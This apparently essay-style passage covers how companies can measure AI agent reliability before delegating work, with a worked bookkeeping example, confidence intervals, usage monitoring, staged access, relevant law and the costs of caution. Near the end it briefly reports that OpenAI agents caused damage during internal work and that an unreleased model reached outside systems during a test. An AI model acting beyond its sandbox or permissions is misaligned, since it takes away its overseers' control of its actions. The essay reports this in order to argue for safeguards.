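Repeating tasks helps find the ones on which a model is erratic. Rephrasing the request is worth trying too, since two people may word it differently. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent can book a flight for "Friday morning" but gets the date wrong when someone else writes "Friday AM".

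If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that r independent runs include both a success and a failure is 1 − pʳ − (1 − p)ʳ. Five runs will therefore show both outcomes for 94% of tasks the model completes half the time, but for only 41% of tasks it completes nine times in ten. METR runs each task six times, and even if all six runs succeed, they rule out only failure rates above 39%, at 95% confidence.

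A trial's results also go out of date when the developer updates the model, or when the user's databases and tools change. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals for this reason.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the bookkeeper's company wants to know whether to use the assistant for a new set of suppliers. She has it prepare 50 payments, checks each one thoroughly, and finds that 46 are right, or 92%. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved that figure. With p̂ as the observed rate, n as the number of runs and z = 1.96, one standard formula is

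(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 46 successes in 50 runs, it gives a range of 81% to 97%.

Next she estimates the stakes. A correct payment is worth $10 to the company, and making one by hand takes $6 of her time, for a net gain of $4. An uncaught error costs $40 to sort out. A quick check costs $2 and catches three errors in four. By the break-even rule, delegating without checks is better than leaving a payment unmade if the assistant succeeds more than 80% of the time, and dropping the checks pays above about 93%. The trial suggests that the assistant is above the first threshold but doesn't settle whether it is above the second. Her average gain per payment would be:

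| True success rate | By hand | Delegate and check | Delegate without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | $4.00 | $4.20 | $0.50 |
| 92% | $4.00 | $6.40 | $6.00 |
| 97% | $4.00 | $7.40 | $8.50 |

She should delegate and check. Checking costs her $1.10 more per payment than not checking if the assistant is as good as the trial results allow, but saves her $3.70 if it is as bad as they allow. The table leaves out what she would gain by redoing the payments she catches, which would favour checking slightly more. She has no reason to pay for the roughly 1,600 runs needed to tell a success rate of 92% from one of 93.3%, because the two options are worth almost the same near that threshold.

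She can learn more from which invoices the four errors were on. Suppose all four were among the eight foreign invoices in the trial. The assistant then got 4 of the 8 right, with an interval from 22% to 78%. Even at 78%, delegating and checking would earn $3.60, so she should keep doing those by hand. The assistant got all 42 domestic invoices right, so its failure rate on them is probably below 7%. Compared with checking them, leaving them unchecked would cost her 10 cents a payment if the rate is 7% and save her the full $2 if the assistant never fails, so she should delegate them without routine checks.

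She noticed the split between foreign and domestic invoices only after seeing the errors, and among the many possible ways to divide 50 invoices, one will often separate the errors cleanly by chance. She should run a fresh batch of domestic invoices before she stops checking.

The calculation also assumes that an average error costs $40. If the assistant sent $20,000 to a fraudster once in every 2,000 payments, that fault alone would cost her an average of $10 per payment, more than she could gain. The trial had only a 2.5% chance of revealing it. She can protect herself without more testing if the bank requires a second signature for payments over $500. The same fault would then cost her at most about 25 cents per payment, provided the second person actually checks each payment before signing.

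### Records of use

During ordinary use after the trial, the company can count how often people correct the assistant's work, rerun a task, or take over and finish it themselves. OpenAI counted interventions this way for its research agents. If corrections and retries are common, the model can probably still only just do the work, even if it scores well on benchmarks.

A fall in corrections is harder to interpret, because either the assistant has improved or people have stopped checking. Suppose staff corrected 6% of payments in January and 2% in June. To find out why, the company could thoroughly check 200 of the payments that staff approved in June. If 10 are wrong, about 5% of approved payments contain an error. Adding the 2% that staff corrected gives a failure rate of about 7%. The assistant has not improved, and staff now catch fewer than a third of its errors.

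Approval times can give an earlier warning. If people approve a batch of 40 payments in ten seconds, they are not reading it. A rising share of approvals without edits or questions is a weaker sign, because the share would also rise if the model's work improved. Planted errors, like the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers, measure attention more directly, but the company that plants them has to make sure that none takes effect.

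The main drawback of usage records is that they come too late to protect the first people harmed. Starting with a small group of users limits the damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. When OpenAI gave some of its staff access, new kinds of failure appeared that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

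### What developers can do

A developer can do 3,000 runs for each kind of task, which is impractical for users, and one test would serve all its customers. Developers would help users most by publishing the success rate for each type of task, with the number of runs and the share of tasks that succeeded every time. The bookkeeper would learn much less from an average of 92% than from "42 of 42 domestic invoices and 4 of 8 foreign ones". OpenAI's figures for its research agents show that developers can produce such breakdowns.

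They also need to report results at high reliability. METR says that its 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends and that it expects horizons at higher reliability levels to do the same. If so, users could infer how fast dependable performance is improving, but not how long a task they can delegate today.

Rabanser and colleagues want companies to set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves a sandboxed pilot, much as an aircraft must be certified before it enters service. The minimums would be higher for agents that act without human review. An inconsistent coding assistant with a 90% success rate is only annoying when a person reviews every suggestion, but the same rate could be unacceptable in an agent whose output takes effect immediately.

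The comparison with aviation also shows the limits of testing. The strictest level of one industrial safety standard requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. By the rule for clean runs, showing this would take about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure. Showing that a system meets the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such an error. Engineers in these industries therefore have to design systems so that a single fault does not lead to disaster.

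For AI agents, the equivalent is to limit actions that nobody can reverse. Developers can hold payments for a day before they leave the account and send deleted files to a folder the agent cannot empty. An agent that only needs to read a database should not have permission to change it. These limits reduce the harm from each failure (L in the formula), even when the developer has misjudged how often the model fails. They matter most for agents that are usually right, because nobody is likely to be monitoring them.

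Developers should take the same precautions with their own staff, who use new models first. OpenAI's agents did their damage in June 2026 during internal work, before any release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. OpenAI's November 2026 rules, *Managing frontier AI risk*, require one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The first review would not have protected outsiders from an agent that was still in training, so limits on network access are needed too.

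### What the law requires

Existing law requires some developers to say what a model is for, but rarely how often it succeeds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish each model's intended uses and any general restrictions when they release it. The Act mainly addresses catastrophic risk and does not require developers to publish success rates on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to show how it complies with the Act, says that its risk assessments can draw on monitoring after release and on investigations of serious incidents. These could provide evidence from actual use, but about systemic risks rather than ordinary tasks such as processing invoices.

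The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Articles 13 and 15 call for the instructions to state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured that accuracy. An invoice assistant would probably not count as high-risk. Even for systems that do, a single accuracy figure can leave out a lot, as the dispute over New York City's chatbot showed.

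Liability can give companies a reason to find out whether a deployment is marginal. Rabanser and colleagues recount a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked elsewhere. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay damages. If courts elsewhere take the same view, a company that puts a marginal system in front of its customers will bear more of the losses, so under the break-even rule it should wait longer or check more.

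### What the precautions cost

Caution costs money even when it is justified. If the assistant's true success rate is 92% and the company makes 1,000 payments a month, having the bookkeeper keep working by hand costs $2,400 a month more than delegating and checking. Long trials are especially wasteful when models improve quickly. A company that spends six months proving that a model is 99% reliable may want to use a newer model by the time it finishes.

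Restricting access also slows developers' learning about a model's failures. OpenAI discovered some of its long-running model's failures only because staff were using it, and a developer that allowed no one to use a model before testing was complete might never have known what to test for. Staged access is a compromise, since a small group of users finds common failures quickly but will probably miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks.

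Any published measure can also be gamed. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise their reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use good scores to justify deploying a system too early. Even a useless model can score well on some of the measures. A model that always fails is perfectly consistent and predictable, so Pacchiardi and colleagues score a model's accuracy together with how well its failures can be predicted.

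A company can game its own usage records too. If managers reward staff for making few corrections, staff will make fewer, and the assistant will appear to have improved. Thorough checks of a random sample are harder to manipulate, as long as the people who do them have nothing to gain from a good result.
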